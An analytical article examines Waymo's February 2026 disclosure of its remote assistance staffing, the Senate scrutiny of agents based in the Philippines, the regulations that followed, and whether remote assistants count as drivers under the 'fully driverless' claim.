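Waymo disclosed the size and location of its remote assistance team in February 2026, after Senator Markey asked. The figures cover the whole fleet, which by then carried passengers in six cities, and Waymo gave no separate figures for Phoenix.

### The hearing and the letter

On February 3, 2026, Markey (2026) wrote to Waymo's chief executives that self-driving companies had published little about their remote staff, including whether those people were in the United States. The next day Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Under questioning from Markey, Peña said that some of Waymo's remote agents worked in the Philippines. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Markey called this unacceptable and a safety issue.

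Peña did not tell the committee how many agents were abroad. The day after the hearing, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, complained in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo had dodged that question and the question of whether the agents are drivers.

Waymo disclosed its staffing numbers on February 17, in McNamara's letter to Markey and a blog post. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. They work at four centres, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. About half of the agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet had just over 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 paid rides a week.

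Keeping 70 seats filled day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week. If each agent works 40 hours, Waymo and its contractors need about 300 agents, and more to cover holidays and sickness.

### Licences, training and location

Every agent must hold a driver's licence, but those in the Philippines need only a Philippine one. They must also speak English at an upper-intermediate level. Waymo trains them on "local road rules", presumably those where the cars drive. Outside vendors manage them under Waymo's supervision.

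All applicants need a clean driving record for at least five years and must pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Every three months, 45 percent of agents take a random drug and alcohol test. Training includes lectures, time spent watching experienced agents, simulations built from recordings of real events, and supervised work with the live tools. Agents repeat their certification training every six months. They typically work nine-hour shifts and can log out for a break when they are tired. At Aurora, whose remote staff are all in the United States, shifts last 12 hours, according to Interiano.

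Markey's office published its report on the seven companies on March 31. Waymo was the only one with remote staff abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of remote staff had no US driver's licence. The office argued that a foreign licence cannot replace a US driving exam, because the rules of the road differ. This worry is reasonable, since someone who has never driven in the United States may not know by habit that traffic in both directions often has to stop for a school bus. Waymo relies on training to make up for this, but has not published any results from it.

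The agent who made the best-known error, the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, was in Michigan, so that error does not support the case against overseas staff. It is evidence that remote assistance can fail, but only a comparison of error rates would show whether agents in Manila make mistakes more often than agents in Michigan. Waymo could presumably make that comparison, since it measures every agent on correctness.

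Other objections to overseas staffing concern security and accountability. The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* dismissed the security risk because a hacker could attack the link between agent and car just as well if the agent were in Kansas. In its view, Waymo had chosen the Philippines for cheaper labour, and the loss of local jobs was a fairer complaint. The hacking argument does not address another concern raised by Markey's office, that foreign centres may operate under foreign data-protection laws. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, defended remote assistance in general but agreed that work across borders makes accountability and oversight harder. For example, interviewing an agent who gave a wrong answer would take an American investigator longer at a vendor's office in the Philippines than at the centre in Michigan,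 and might need another government's help.

### What 70 people can do

Waymo has about 43 cars for each agent (3,000 cars and 70 agents), but agents have no cars assigned to them, and many of the cars are parked or charging at any moment. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the agents as "overseeing" the robotaxis, which makes the ratio sound like the number of cars each agent supervises.

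Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, which averages about 23,800 miles every hour, or 340 for each of the 70 agents on duty. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, including stops at traffic lights, about 1,190 are driving at once, or 17 for each agent. At an average of 30 miles an hour, there would still be 11 for each agent. Seventy people can't drive that many cars, so the figures rule out routine remote driving.

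Waymo's staffing disclosures are consistent with frequent help. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time and every agent were always busy, the agents could together answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. Waymo's cars cover about ten miles per paid ride, presumably including the empty miles between passengers, so each ride could involve three or four answers. If agents spent only a tenth of their time on requests, there would be one answer every 28 miles, or about one for every three rides. The disclosures fit either rate.

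The actual rate of answers must be well below one every 2.8 miles. Some of the 70 agents deal with collisions or the police, and others check whether a cabin is clean. To reply within seconds, the team also needs people waiting for the next question. When nearly everyone is busy, a queue forms, as it did during the San Francisco power cut. Cars could send questions much more often than agents answer them because, according to McNamara, cars resolve most of the questions on their own.

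If each agent helps one car at a time, the team can attend to at most 70 of the 1,190 moving cars, or about 6 percent, however long a request takes. The other 94 percent are driving without a remote assistance agent. This strongly supports Waymo's account of ordinary driving, and it relies only on the company's headcount and mileage and a guess about average speed.

The figures are also ten months old, and Waymo does not seem to have published a newer count of agents. Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). McNamara expected requests per mile to keep falling and staffing to change accordingly.

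### What Waymo kept confidential

Markey had asked how often cars use remote assistance, and how often the human input changes the car's driving plan. McNamara answered neither question. He wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, so it has a figure for Phoenix, but that the numbers are trade secrets because they would show competitors how Waymo's engineering is progressing and how the company plans to grow.

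Waymo also withheld its internal manuals, incident logs and "operator-to-vehicle ratios", although anyone can calculate an average ratio from the same letter. Waymo may have meant the ratios it uses to plan staffing, which would reveal more about how much help it expects the cars to need.

McNamara also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the system performs. This argument has some merit, because a cautious car that requests help before crossing a dark junction will send more requests than a less cautious one that crosses without it. May Mobility similarly told Markey that companies do not measure sessions in a standard way, so their figures can't be compared.

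But that is a reason to publish a better number, which Markey had requested. Waymo could report the share of sessions that change the car's plan, which would exclude the questions that cars resolve themselves and most routine checks. It could also report the share of trips that cars complete without an answer from an agent. A competitor might learn something from either figure, but so would the public. Waymo already uses its crash statistics to argue that its cars are safe.

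None of the seven companies disclosed how often their cars get help. Waymo was otherwise more open than some of the others, giving the number of agents on duty and its typical delays, while Tesla gave neither.

### New rules since the disclosures

On the day his report came out, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. His letter was milder than the report, and in it he granted that remote staff are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. NHTSA does not appear to have replied publicly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also promised a bill setting standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, for latency and for reporting, but he does not seem to have introduced it yet.

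On July 30, NHTSA announced that it would update its guidance on automated driving for the first time since 2017. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) lists remote assistance among the topics. The agency will release draft chapters one at a time and accept comments for at least a year, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Such guidance does not bind companies. Fischer also describes a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would require a hotline for emergency services, with a 30-second standard for answering calls.

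California has gone further with a law that was enacted on September 30, 2026, and takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could happen at once, and remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

An earlier version of the bill went much further, requiring a remote worker for every three vehicles. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ratio ignored how often cars request help. Across Waymo's whole February fleet, it would have required 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. According to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, an earlier version also applied the location and licence rules to remote assistants. CalMatters'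 summary of the final law mentions only remote drivers.

That change makes the definitions important. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) analysed the June version, which defined a remote driver as someone who takes over part or all of the driving in real time, including braking and steering, when the system needs a fallback. It defined remote assistance as giving the car information, advice or revised goals. If the final law kept those definitions, Waymo's agents in the Philippines can probably continue as before. Using Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car at 2 miles an hour could count as remote driving, but only US staff are allowed to use it.

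Washington, DC, is considering a broader bill, revised on November 9, that would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set ratios of operators to cars and require a driver's licence, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

California's law will also require quarterly data on crashes, immobilised cars and how quickly field crews respond. The summary does not list the number of remote assistance requests among the required data, so the figure Markey most wanted may remain secret.

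### Whether an answer counts as driving

Waymo says its system performs the whole dynamic driving task, even while receiving advice. Koopman argues this wording hides what the agents do. At the hearing, Waymo said the car is always "in charge" of the driving task, and he replied that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. If an agent tells the car what colour a traffic light is, the agent has done part of the driving. Koopman wrote that this had happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

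SAE's standard partly supports him because it counts classifying objects as part of the task. On that reading, the agent who answered "No" about the school bus was performing part of the task, and did it badly.

His other arguments are weaker. Waymo had called an agent's reply "just one additional input", and Koopman answered that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. But a driver uses the pedal continuously to control the car's speed, while an agent answers one question several seconds after the car sends it, and the car controls its own speed throughout. A closer comparison is a driver who can't read a street sign and asks a passenger. Few people would call that passenger a driver, even though the passenger does some of the seeing.

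Koopman also suggested that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it waits for help, then return to Level 4. Level 2 requires a person to supervise the system constantly and step in at once if it makes a mistake. Waymo's agents have no brake or steering wheel, so they can't step in this way, and the car must keep watching for cyclists and pedestrians by itself. Level 2 therefore describes this poorly, even if Koopman is right that a person does part of the task.

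Koopman challenged Waymo to state in writing that its remote assistants are not drivers. Twelve days later, McNamara wrote that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". That is close to the statement Koopman asked for, though he could reply that it only denies full remote driving.

Koopman thinks the word "driver" matters because it bears on qualifications, licences, jurisdiction and accountability for mistakes. Lawmakers can settle those issues without deciding whether the agents drive. Miller compares the agents to air traffic controllers, who don't fly planes but still have government licences. Koopman himself wrote that the question is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

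Markey's office wrote that if people frequently help the cars, the cars still rely heavily on human intervention, which undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. Nobody outside the companies knows how often people help. The kind of help matters too. A car that sent a request about a dirty cabin after every ride would need a lot of human help but could still do all of its own driving. Ten requests a day for a path around a blockage would be stronger evidence of limits in its driving.

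Miller and The Autopian thought the reaction to the hearing was overblown, and both pointed out that Waymo had described remote assistance in detail in May 2024. Miller argued that asking for help is good design, because a car that can't ask must either freeze or continue with too little information. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. But he criticised the industry for preferring not to draw attention to remote assistance.

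Waymo's use of remote staff was already public, so Markey's office overstated its case when it called them "largely unknown to the public". The tool for moving a car remotely at 2 mph may also have been on record before McNamara's letter. A reader commenting on The Autopian's article quoted a safety plan, filed by Waymo with California's utilities regulator in October 2025, that mentioned moving a car remotely at very low speed. But the number and location of the agents were new information, and Waymo has still not said publicly how often they help.

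The Autopian also argued that the cars' mistakes around school buses were evidence that no human was driving, because a person would have made fewer, but in the Austin case a person made the mistake.

### Three meanings of "fully driverless"

People who argue about whether the service is "fully driverless" often define the term differently. The simplest definition is that nobody sits in the driver's seat. Waymo's public rides in Phoenix have met that test since October 2020, except when a roadside worker gets in and drives. It is a weak test because a remotely driven car would also pass it.

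Waymo's own 2020 definition also excludes remote drivers. The staffing figures support the company, since 70 people could not be driving the fleet, and TÜV SÜD's auditors concluded that the agents' work was assistance. However, Koopman's argument about classifying objects is persuasive if one reads SAE's definition literally, and the 2 mph tool, which had not been used outside training as of February, might amount to remote driving. Neither gives much reason to think that people routinely drive Waymo's cars remotely, so "driverless" fairly describes nearly all of the service's driving under Waymo's definition.

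Waymo's cars cannot finish every trip without a person's judgement. Johnson's van in Chandler needed a roadside worker to complete its trip, and in San Francisco cars waited at dark traffic lights for agents to reply. Level 4 does not require a car to finish every trip, and Waymo's technical papers are consistent with that. But many passengers probably take "fully driverless" to mean that the car can finish any trip without a person's judgement, and the word "fully" in Waymo's announcements invites that reading. How misleading the word is depends on how many trips need help, and Waymo has not published that number.
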